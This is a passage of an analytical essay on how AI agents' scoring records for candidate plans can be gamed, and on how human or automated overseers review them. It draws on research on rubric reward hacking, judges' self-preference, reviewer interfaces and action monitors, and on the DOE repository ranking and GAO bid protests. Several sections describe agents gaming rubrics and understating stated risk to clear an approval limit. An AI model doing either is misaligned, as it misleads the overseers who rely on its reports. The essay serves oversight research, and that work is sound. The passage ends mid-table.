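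Fixed criteria could make the problem worse. Yang, Guo and colleagues suspect that models mainly exploit generic criteria, such as "well-organized", because the same trick earns reward on every question. Most rubrics also have some criteria specific to the question, but a record for database repairs would have the same three columns every time.

Plans are easier to check than medical answers in one way, because overseers can compare some of the scores with what happened. The rubric experiments had no such outcomes and could rely only on better judges.

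The drift also took hundreds of training steps. An agent that is no longer in training won't change its habits because of one rejection, though it might resubmit the plan with a lower stated risk if the software tells it that the limit is 3%. The models in these experiments were much smaller than today's leading ones, but larger models didn't avoid the problem, at least in the range tested. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their weak-judge medical run with models twice and nearly five times as large, the share of rejected credits rose by about 25 points each time.

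### Models scoring their own work

Even without any reward, models favour what they have written. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. All eight models favoured their own answers, with or without a rubric. Telling them which model had written each answer reduced the effect by 0.09 positions.

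Because the comparison uses the same answer throughout, a model can't get a high figure just by writing good answers. But the result doesn't necessarily mean that models recognise their own work and favour it. A model that thinks a good answer should mention side effects will tend to mention them when it writes and look for them when it judges. Similarly, whatever an agent overlooked when it drew up plan C, it will probably overlook again when it estimates the plan's risk.

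Precise criteria leave less to a judge's taste but don't remove its bias toward its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it themselves. On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, but this ratio compares rare mistakes with even rarer ones, because GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. On the instruction-following test, the bias was statistically clear for only two of the 12 judges.

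The bias often extended to other models from the same family. A fresh copy of the agent's own model, which Herd proposed as a reviewer, would therefore probably share much of the agent's bias. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

If the same agent wrote every plan on the list, a general preference for its own work raises all the scores and may not change which plan wins. This bias matters more when the list includes a plan from another source, or when a plan has to stay under a fixed limit. Suppose an agent underestimates the risk of its own plans by one percentage point. Plans A, B and C would keep their order, but a plan with a 3.5% risk would be scored at 2.5% and pass a 3% limit.

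### Accurate overall, wrong about the choice at hand

A scorer can look reliable across many tasks but still be poor at choosing between the options for a single task. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. But picking the answer with the highest score improved on a random pick by only 21% as much as a perfect judge would have. GPT-5 chose the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

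Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts. The answers to an easy prompt may all be good and the answers to a hard one all bad, so a judge can reach a decent overall correlation just by giving higher scores to answers to easy prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied in 67% of comparisons.

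The same thing could happen with repairs. Suppose every plan for a healthy database carries a risk of around 1%, and every plan for a failing one around 10%. An agent that writes "1%" for every plan on a healthy database and "10%" for every plan on a failing one will look well calibrated over several hundred repairs, but its estimates won't help anyone choose between plans A and C. Rewarding the agent for overall accuracy would mostly teach it to tell healthy databases from failing ones.

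When GPT-5 compared two answers directly and had to say which was better, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement, against 21% when it scored the same answers separately. The test included 500 easy pairs, which raise both figures, and the gain from direct comparison was less consistent with four candidates and a limited number of calls. However, Pombal and colleagues found that models favour their own work considerably more in direct comparisons than when they check criteria one at a time. Direct comparison therefore looks better for choosing among plans by the same author than for comparing an agent's plan with somebody else's.

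### Defences and what they cost

The most obvious defence is to have something other than the agent score the plans. The experiments support this, provided the scorer is strong and comes from a different model family. Yang, Guo and colleagues note that their stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token as the one they trained with. That matters when a single training step can involve hundreds of answers, but the extra cost would be trivial for one repair of a live database. A bigger difficulty is that if the scorer is given only the agent's description of plan B, any errors or omissions in that description will affect the score. To estimate the risk independently, the scorer would have to inspect the database, which takes time and gives a second system access to the data.

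Changing the criteria makes it harder for a model to rely on one trick. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no criterion earns reward every time. It scores all the answers to a question on the same reduced rubric, which keeps the comparison between them fair. The table shows the stronger judge's average score late in training, in percent, for each share of the rubric dropped.

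| Model | Medical: none | Medical: 30% | Medical: 50% | Science: none | Science: 30% | Science: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping criteria costs almost nothing and usually helped, but it only slowed the decline. The 8B model's science score had peaked at 67.5% without any dropout, so stopping there would have beaten every late result in the table. Finding the peak requires the expensive judge or a substitute for it. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none in the one setting where the researchers tried it.

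Leaving out criteria at random works less well when the criteria overlap. If two criteria mean nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only a quarter of the time, so the same trick still earns reward in the other three quarters. Leaving out similar criteria together gave better results at every model size.

Bevan and Hood recommend something similar for hospitals. Officials would publish the general standards and the method of assessment but keep the exact tests secret until afterwards, much as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not what speed triggers it. An agent can only score its plans on criteria it knows, but overseers could withhold a few others and have someone else apply them later.

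Uncertainty can also cause problems when the people in charge can change the criteria as they like. Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003), in *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures*, studied a large financial services firm that based branch managers' bonuses on a balanced scorecard, which combines financial results with other measures. Superiors decided how much each measure counted. They put most of the weight on financial results, ignored some measures that predicted later financial performance, used factors that weren't on the scorecard, and changed their criteria from quarter to quarter. After many complaints about favouritism and uncertainty, the firm abandoned the scorecard and paid bonuses by a formula based on revenue alone. Random changes under a published rule avoid the favouritism, but they make it harder to compare one record with the next.

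Overseers can also look for weaknesses in the criteria before any agent does. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion. The same model, in a separate role, then judges whether the defect is real. If it is, the model revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In one of the paper's examples, an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia would meet a rubric that requires only the capital.

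In the database example, an attacker might propose copying all the customer records to an unprotected public server before the repair. This is quick and cheap, with very little risk of data loss, so the table would give it an excellent total. The overseers would learn that they need a criterion or a veto for privacy.

The revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single pass and 74.0% for the best rival method. Models trained with the revised rubrics did better in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by small margins. The method needs many model calls for each rubric, though only once, and a mistaken judge can introduce bad criteria. The evidence that it reduces gaming is indirect. The trained models still did better after adjustments for length and style, but the researchers didn't track the gap between a training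 judge's scores and those of a stronger judge.

Rewarding agents for scores that match what happened seems better than rewarding them for good-looking scores. Developers could penalise the squared difference between the stated risk of a loss and the outcome, counted as 1 if a loss occurs and 0 if not. An agent then minimises its average penalty by stating the true probability. But the incentive to be accurate is tiny when risks are small. If the true risk is 2%, writing "1%" raises the average penalty by only 0.01², or 0.0001, so even a small reward for getting plans approved would outweigh it.

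If nobody carries out a plan, there is no outcome to check its scores against. An agent that favors plan C can therefore exaggerate the risk of plan A, and if plan A is rejected, no result will contradict the exaggeration. Overseers could try some rejected plans on copies of the database, but that would mean doing part of the work twice.

The remaining defence is to keep the record out of training. This removes the direct pressure on the record, but it also gives up a way to make records more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to report weights whose true values they knew, and its reports of other weights also became more accurate. That training rewarded reports for being correct rather than impressive, so a sensible rule might allow training on the record only where developers know the right answer.

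Agents may learn to understate risk even if the reward formula leaves out the table. Suppose a training environment blocks every plan with a stated risk above 3% and rewards the agent only for finished repairs. An agent that estimates a higher risk still earns more by writing "2.9%", because a blocked plan earns no reward. To prevent this, developers would have to approve plans in training without using the agent's own estimates, but then the agent would get no practice with the approval rule it will face in real use.

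## Do people catch more bad plans when they are shown structured reasons?

No published experiment seems to have measured how many bad plans reviewers stop when they are given a table of plans, scores and weights. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) proposes that agents show people the criteria they intend to apply before starting work, but leaves the question of when reviewing the criteria helps to a future user study. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with other kinds of structured information, such as checklists of requirements, diagrams of an agent's steps and summaries of what an action would do. Structure often helped people understand what an agent had done, but it less consistently helped them catch mistakes. In one study, it mainly made them more confident.

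### Approving a single action

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or reject actions that an agent proposed. In one case, a user has told the agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks for permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to object.

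Each volunteer used one of four interfaces to decide on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The simplest interface described the action briefly, and another gave the exact command. The log interface added the user's instructions and a full list of the agent's steps in order. The summary interface contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the agent had built an attachment from raw invoice rows. It left the volunteers to decide whether that broke the user's instructions.

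| Interface | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Instructions and linked summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Organising the facts made decisions a little faster and may have stopped more bad requests, but 20 people per interface are too few to be sure. After statistical adjustment, volunteers with the summary approved 7.9 percentage points fewer bad requests than those with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference about this size, an experiment would need roughly 450 independent decisions about bad requests per interface, but this one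 had 120.

The summary also seems to have led people to reject more good requests. With the summary, they rejected ten more bad requests out of 120 than with the log, and two more good ones, although the difference for good requests could easily be chance. Bad requests are presumably much rarer in ordinary use. If one request in 100 is bad and people behave as they did in the experiment, then among 10,000 requests they would reject about 8 more bad ones with the summary than with the log, and about 165 more good ones. That may still be worthwhile if a rejected request only gets a second look, but a test of score records has to count both the bad requests people approve and the good ones they reject.

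These facts all came from a separate recorder that logged the agent's commands, not from the agent's own account. In the database example, however, the 1% risk for plan C comes from the agent. Hossain and colleagues say the next step is to show reviewers wrong summaries and see whether they notice, which is also the main thing to find out about score records.

### Faster reviews, no more errors caught

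The results are less encouraging when the structured information repeats what the agent believes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the standard interface, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

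The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when they had a short text with linked evidence, and 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

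In the third study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into the full interface. A green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross beside each requirement showed whether the agent had met it. Participants judged four answers with the standard interface and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong.

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the standard interface and 230 with the new one. Dividing the 41 seconds saved by a spread of about 62 seconds and applying the correction gives a g of −0.65. Across all answers, the saving was only 12 seconds, a g of −0.29.

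Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 correct judgments out of 48 to 37, an effect size of 0.18. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the two extra correct judgments came from accepting right answers they had wrongly rejected with the standard interface.

Participants also rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 7. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.64 with the standard interface and 4.82 with the new one, an effect size of 0.85. When they accepted a right answer, it was 5.05 with the standard interface and 4.71 with the new one. Low confidence was therefore a useful sign that an accepted answer might be wrong only with the standard interface.

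The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the ticks contributed to the false confidence. A score record that repeats the agent's own estimates would have the same weakness.

A sample of 12 is large enough to discover common kinds of mistakes. If a third of users would make a certain mistake, there is an over 99% chance that at least one of 12 participants makes it. But the sample is too small to measure precisely how much an interface helps. The 95% interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface could make people moderately worse or much better. The interval for the −0.65 estimate includes zero. The interval for the 0.85 estimate barely excludes zero, and that estimate rests on 11 judgments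 per interface, so the false confidence is a warning sign, and someone should try to replicate the result.

### Plans that look plausible

People who use a score record usually have to judge plans that the agent hasn't carried out yet, and people seem to be bad at spotting flaws in such plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working through six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. Depending on their group, participants could edit the agent's plan, correct its actions as it carried out the plan, do both, or do neither. Three of the six plans were flawed. Depending on the plan and the group, only 3% to 27% of participants said they didn't trust a flawed plan to produce the correct outcome. Letting people edit the plans did not significantly improve this.

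These figures overstate how gullible people were, because He and colleagues counted trust in any flawed plan as a mistake. One of the flawed plans, for paying off a credit card, led to the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. The most clearly flawed plan put two currency trades in one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it never completed both trades unless someone edited the plan. Between 11% and 27% of participants distrusted this plan, but even here they had to remember a technical rule from a tutorial to see the problem.

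Editing also made good plans worse. The three good plans started with a quality rating of 5 out of 5, but averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 in the groups that could edit them. Editing did help with the currency trades, raising the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. Overseers who can change a table's scores and weights might likewise spoil some good tables while repairing a few bad ones.

Watching the agent work helped when it made the mistake while carrying out the plan. The agent had a good plan for a trip to Japan but usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, which no review of the plan, even a structured one, would have caught. The success rate was 3% to 6% when the agent worked alone and 22% to 23% when people could correct its actions.

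Reviewers might do better if the software made them think before approving. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from an AI system. They planted an error in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant extra steps. Before giving a final verdict, 45 participants had to identify an assumption behind at least one step. Another 50 had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. Another 59 answered both questions, and 60 just clicked a button to continue.

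People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed plans least often, and people who answered only the what-if question accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who just clicked to continue.

The size of any benefit is unclear because the paper's main text and appendix disagree. In the main text, the assumptions group is the most accurate. In the appendix, a statistical model estimates accuracy at 33% for that group, 42% for those who answered both questions, 52% for those who only clicked and 58% for the what-if group. The appendix may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, because it also shows people doing better on the flawed plans, while the main text shows them doing worse. If so, the estimates become 67%, 58%, 48% and 42%, in the same order.

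This weakly supports asking overseers to name an assumption before they approve a plan, for example that plan C's 1% risk depends on last night's backup being intact. The study also shows why it isn't enough to ask overseers whether they like a record. Participants rated answering both questions as more helpful than answering either one alone, but doing so did not significantly improve their judgments.

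### Errors that structure can reveal

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for a structured display. In 46 sessions, twenty regular users of AI agents checked tasks that an agent had finished. They always had a chat window with the agent's progress and results, and in half of the sessions they also had an interactive diagram of the steps, which software had built from the log of the agent's actions. Their judgments of whether the task had succeeded were correct in 15 of the 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of the 23 without it.

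Every task contained an error, so a participant who always answered that the agent had failed would have had a perfect score. The diagram may have made people better at telling good work from bad, or it may just have made them more suspicious. Its effect also varied a great deal with the type of error:

| Error | Correct without the diagram | Correct with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
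| The user's instructions mixed up where two groups of articles should go | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The user's instructions left out a separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent failed to filter out customer reviews it had already stored | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The numbers are very small, but the pattern makes sense. The diagram helped most when its shape reflected the error. For example, participants could see that it had branches for two lists of books and none for the third. It helped least when the agent had got a fact wrong.

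A wrong estimate in a score record is an error of fact. If plan C's true risk is 5%, a table that puts it at 1% looks just as complete as a correct one. A table may help an overseer more with omissions than with wrong estimates. The overseer might notice that the table has no column for privacy, or that no plan uses the standby copy of the database, but only if they already know these things matter.

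People who checked one source of information against another, such as the agent's output against the instructions, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10. The comparisons may not explain the whole difference, because careful people are probably more likely to make them and also more likely to be right for other reasons.

In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, by contrast, participants often checked whatever was easiest to verify. Nine of the 12 checked things like the arithmetic, and participants missed errors elsewhere. The arithmetic is also the easiest part of a score record to verify, and code can check it perfectly. An overseer would do better to compare the 1% with something outside the table, such as the last successful test of the backup.

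### Reasons that make wrong advice persuasive

A score record is also advice, because it marks one plan as the best. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases received an AI recommendation on each legal requirement. They followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and the gains from correct recommendations outweighed the losses from wrong ones. This is encouraging for score records that include reasons for each criterion. But the AI system was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement, so following it was usually a good idea.

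Other experiments found that AI assistance helped people little when the AI was wrong, or even made them do worse than they would have alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested assistance on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked whether sentences were factually correct. When the model was wrong, people who saw its verdict with either its evidence and reasoning or its confidence did worse than people with no help. Showing the verdict alone caused no statistically significant drop.

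Supporting detail can therefore make people less likely to reject a wrong verdict. A score record is almost entirely supporting detail, and its totals could easily work like a confidence score, although nobody has tested this.

### False precision

In the original record, plan C's lead of 7.5 points over plan B is worth only $75 at the overseers' prices, and it would disappear if plan C's risk were 1.6% instead of 1%. An agent can rarely know the risk of a database repair that accurately. A reviewer who sees totals calculated to one decimal place may conclude that plan C is clearly better and that the agent weighed the options carefully, when it only made a guess and did correct arithmetic with it.

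The record could present the same numbers in a way that draws attention to the doubtful estimate. It could show that plan C leads by $75 but that plan B wins if plan C's risk is above 1.6%. It could also give a range. If plan C's risk is between 0.5% and 3%, its total cost at the overseers' prices is between $637.50 and $950, compared with $775 for plan B. An honest record would then show that the agent can't tell which plan is better.

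Reviewers seem to want this kind of guidance on which cases to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), researchers asked people to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most participants first regraded every test themselves. They later proposed concentrating on extreme scores and on borderline cases, such as students who might have failed because the system gave them too few points. An agent's overseer could use the margin of victory to find the borderline cases without first rescoring the plans in every table.

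Seeing the plans an agent rejected could also help people catch bad ones. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, showing people two model outputs with contrasting verdicts seemed to reduce their tendency to follow the model when it was wrong. One of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants complained that when an agent cites only its own route to an answer, people can check only that route. But the rejected plans would help less if the agent filled the list with decoys.

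Overseers may be better able to question the trade-off rates than the rest of the table, because they know the business better than they know the database. Wu and colleagues' diagram was most useful for errors in the user's own instructions, and a wrong trade-off rate is that kind of error. Overseers would also need to check a standing rate only once, while every repair comes with new risk estimates.

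The record should show the source of each estimate. A 1% estimate based on 300 similar repairs deserves much more trust than one based on no data, but both produce the same score. The aquarium error would have been much easier to notice if the agent had marked the child's price as a guess. Participants in the same research also wanted to know when an agent had looked for something and failed to find it.

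Reviewers may use even a well-designed record as a shortcut. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. One of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Reviewers could come to treat the highest total as a guarantee that a plan is good, and stop reading the rest of the table. Software could hide the totals until the reviewer has picked a plan, though this would slow every approval and might annoy people enough that they pick at random.

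### How long a review takes

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 33 seconds per decision with the linked summary. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants took nearly four minutes on average to check an answer with the new interface. At those rates, reviewing 100 actions a day would take 55 minutes with the summary and more than six hours with the interface. Reviewing them from a short description alone would take 27 minutes, but reviewers who worked that way approved more than half of the bad requests.

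A four-minute delay is trivial before a ten-hour repair of a live database, but far too long for an agent that asks for permission every few minutes. The reviewers in these experiments also knew that someone was studying their decisions. People who approve the same kind of table every day will probably spend less time on each one.

### Could another model read the records?

Software can do part of this job when it has reliable facts. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that compares an agent's logged actions with the user's instructions. It flagged 107 of 120 cases where an action would break the instructions, and 5 of 120 harmless cases. When the monitor could block actions, the number of runs with a forbidden action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. When the log was incomplete, the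 monitor caught 64% of violations that build up over several steps, down from 86%.

A language model could probably make similar comparisons with score records. It could check whether the agent used the overseers' prices, whether 1% fits the results of similar repairs, and whether the company's repair manual contains a better plan. It would not get tired after 300 tables. But it would need information beyond the table to check the estimates, and it should come from a different model family than the agent.

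The most practical use may be to choose which records people read. Suppose a model matched the monitor's accuracy and one plan in 100 was bad. Out of 10,000 plans, it would flag about 90 bad ones and 410 good ones. At 33 seconds each, people could review the flagged plans in under five hours, while all 10,000 would take about 92 hours. If they caught bad plans as often as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the linked summary, they would stop about 68 of the 100 bad plans, compared with 76 if they read everything. The model would miss about 11 bad plans, so the overseers should also read a random sample of the records it didn't flag.

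## Have written scoring records helped outside auditors of human decisions?

Written scoring records have helped outsiders find weak points in decisions, but they haven't always changed the outcome. Two American examples are unusually well documented. In 1986 the Department of Energy (DOE) scored five possible sites for a nuclear waste repository and published the analysis. When federal agencies award contracts, losing bidders can ask an outside office to examine how the agency judged their bids. Nobody can rerun these decisions without the records, so the evidence shows how people used the records but not how much the records improved the decisions.

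### Five places to bury nuclear waste

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Department of Energy (DOE) to nominate at least five sites and recommend three of them to the President for detailed study, which included digging shafts to the depth planned for the repository. The department expected each study to cost more than $500 million. *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites for the Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987) gives a figure of up to $1 billion per site.

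Three of the nominated sites were in salt: Richton Dome in Mississippi, Deaf Smith County in Texas and Davis Canyon in Utah. Yucca Mountain in Nevada is made of tuff, a rock formed from volcanic ash, and Hanford in Washington State is on basalt.

In 1984 the department had ranked the sites by three simple methods. So many people criticised these methods that the department redid one as a formal multiattribute utility analysis, which extends the weighted sum to uncertain outcomes. It also asked a board of the National Academy of Sciences to review the work. DOE (1986) includes the analysis, the board's comments, the sites' ratings and the trade-offs between objectives.

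Two of the objectives were to limit harm to health after the repository closed, one for the first 10,000 years and one for the next 90,000. The other four covered the period before closure: health and safety, the environment, effects on local communities, and cost. The department divided these four into 14 measures.

Six panels of technical specialists developed the measures and scored the sites. Four senior managers set the trade-offs, including how much money it was worth spending to avoid a death, while decision analysts questioned them. The managers had not seen the formal estimates for the sites, and the specialists did not know the trade-offs until the analysts combined them with the estimates. The field offices that ran the repository programme, and their main contractors, took no part in the scoring. Separating these roles made it hard for anyone to adjust a score until a favoured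 site won, whereas an agent that supplies both the scores and the weights can easily do this.

For the period after closure, a site that only just met the legal limit on radioactive releases would score 0, and the best possible site would score 100. All five sites scored between 99.76 and 99.99. Hanford had the highest expected releases, but they were only 0.2% of the limit. The safety of the buried waste was supposed to matter most, but it barely affected the ranking, because even with 90% of the total weight on this period, the gap between the best and worst sites would be worth about 0.2 points out of 100.

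That left the 14 measures for the period before closure. The order of the sites depended on which of them one counted:

| Measures counted | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and safety (8) | Richton | Deaf Smith | Davis | Yucca | Hanford |
| Environment and communities (4) | Hanford | Yucca | Deaf Smith | Richton | Davis |
| Cost (2) | Yucca | Richton | Deaf Smith | Davis | Hanford |
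| All 14 | Yucca | Richton | Deaf Smith | Davis | Hanford |
| All except cost (12) | Hanford | Yucca | Deaf Smith | Richton | Davis |

Adding the scores for the period after closure did not change the order for all 14 measures, with Yucca Mountain first and Hanford last. On May 28, 1986, the Secretary of Energy announced that the President had approved Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith County and Hanford for study (The Radioactive Exchange, *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository*, 1986).

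### How the last site made the list

DOE's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) gives the reasons. Costs had determined the computed ranking, although the department's 1984 guidelines put them among the least important considerations. The cost estimates were preliminary, and Hanford's in particular fell sharply if one discounted spending decades away. Studying Hanford would cost about as much as studying any other site. Without the costs of building the repository and transporting the waste, Hanford ranked first.

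The point about preliminary estimates is reasonable. The appeal to the guidelines is weaker because it ignores how much the sites differed on each measure. They differed a lot in cost and hardly at all in safety after closure, so cost could decide the ranking despite its low priority. The department could have given cost less weight, but counting only the other 12 measures gives cost no weight. The managers had decided how much money was worth spending to avoid harm without seeing the estimates that would show which site their answers favoured. The department set those judgments aside after seeing the result.

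The table shows another difficulty for the department. Hanford ranked last on health and safety. It ranked first when costs were excluded only because its advantages for the environment and local communities outweighed its disadvantage on health and safety.

A better argument for Hanford came from the 1982 Act, which required the department to recommend sites in different kinds of rock where practicable, since sites in the same rock may share a flaw. Yucca Mountain was the only site in tuff and Hanford the only one in basalt, so any three sites in three kinds of rock had to include both, whatever they scored. The department could choose only which salt site to add.

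The computed ranking put Richton Dome second and Deaf Smith County third, but the department chose Deaf Smith County over Richton Dome. It explained that Deaf Smith County was in the top three for most combinations of measures it tried, while Richton Dome ranged from first to fourth. Counting top-three finishes is a poor substitute for a set of weights, because the result depends on which combinations one tries. For example, Richton Dome did better on health and safety as a whole, but Deaf Smith County did better if one counted only people at or near the repository.

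The Academy's board had noticed how heavily the ranking depended on cost. It concluded that the method was mainly useful for showing which factors mattered and should not determine the decision. DOE quoted this conclusion to support departing from the ranking. The board's advice seems sound, but it left DOE free to use whatever parts of the analysis suited its choice.

### What outsiders did with the analysis

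Publishing the department's analysis allowed other people to redo it. *Analysis of MUA Decision Methodology*, an outside study, applied the same general method with somewhat more quantitative scales for the period before closure. Construction cost had driven the department's result, but other factors also influenced the scores in the outside study. A critic could therefore argue that cost dominated partly because of the department's scales, not just because of the sites.

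In a separate 1987 paper, Ralph Keeney analysed the decision as a choice between portfolios of sites. The department was choosing three sites but had scored them one at a time, and the three highest-scoring sites may not make the best combination. Its report acknowledged this and said that analysts rarely evaluate every combination because it is much harder. Even accurate scores for individual sites aren't enough to choose a portfolio, because the value of studying one site depends on which others the department studies with it. For instance, a second salt site would add little insurance against a flaw in salt.

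In December 1987, Congress amended the Act to direct the department to study only Yucca Mountain, ending the work at Hanford and Deaf Smith County. Yucca Mountain had come first in the computed ranking, but that probably wasn't why Congress chose it. Nevada had two seats in the House of Representatives, compared with 27 for Texas and eight for Washington.

The record was still useful because a reader in Mississippi or Washington State could find the exact step at which the recommendation departed from the scores, check the reasons and try other assumptions. Without the record, the public would have had little more than the department's assurance that the three sites offered the best combination of characteristics. But the law didn't require the department to follow the scores, and the department recommended the site with the lowest score.

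### When a losing bidder can read the file

Federal contracts produce many more decisions of this kind. An agency announces its criteria for judging bids, evaluates the bids on those criteria and documents why the winner won. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. The agency then has to hand over the relevant documents, and the bidder's outside lawyers can usually read even the confidential ones if they agree to protect them.

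When a bidder protests a contract award, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviews whether the agency's evaluation was reasonable, consistent with the announced criteria and the law, and adequately documented. It does not rescore the bids. GAO gives more weight to what officials wrote during the evaluation than to explanations they produce after the protest. Similarly, an investigator should trust the scoring table an AI agent wrote before repairing a database more than the agent's later account of what went wrong.

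GAO regards point scores only as guides to a decision. If the database plans were bids, an official could choose plan B, with 52.5 points, over plan C, with 60, but would have to explain in the file why saving four hours was worth one more percentage point of risk and an extra $100. An official who chose plan C could also lose a protest if the only reason in the file was its higher score. GAO sustained a protest for roughly this reason in *Shumaker Trucking & Excavating Contractors* (2002), because the official had applied the scoring method mechanically and had not explained the winning proposal's advantages.

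A more recent case was about the criteria. The Air Force wanted portable satellite terminals that already had a certain Army certification. One potential bidder asked whether the terminals needed it by the time companies submitted their proposals, and the Air Force answered "Yes." ATP Gov bid about $300 million with a certified terminal. iGov bid about $180 million with a terminal that needed a modification and would then have to be certified again. The Air Force chose iGov and let it seek the certification afterwards.

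GAO sustained ATP's protest in December 2024. The Air Force may well have had good reasons to prefer the cheaper terminal, but ATP said it would have offered a different, more capable product if it had known that certification could wait. A reader who checked only whether the Air Force chose the better of the two bids would have missed the harm the announced rule did by keeping better offers out of the competition.

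ATP won its protest but did not get the contract. GAO can only recommend a remedy, and the Air Force declined to carry out most of what GAO recommended. According to GAO (2025), the Air Force did not dispute the facts or the law. ATP had filed its protest too late to stop work on the contract automatically, so iGov had kept working on it. The Air Force said that starting again would be too expensive and slow, and that the delay would harm national security. This was the only such refusal in fiscal year 2025, and GAO reported none for fiscal year 2026.

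### Why the protest figures are not an error rate

The table gives GAO's figures for five fiscal years, each ending in September. The sustain rate is the share of decisions on the merits that favored the protester. The effectiveness rate also counts cases in which the agency voluntarily gave the protester some relief, as Covington's *GAO's Annual Bid Protest Report* (2025) explains.

| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Decided on the merits | Sustained | Sustain rate | Effectiveness rate |
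|---|---|---|---|---|---|
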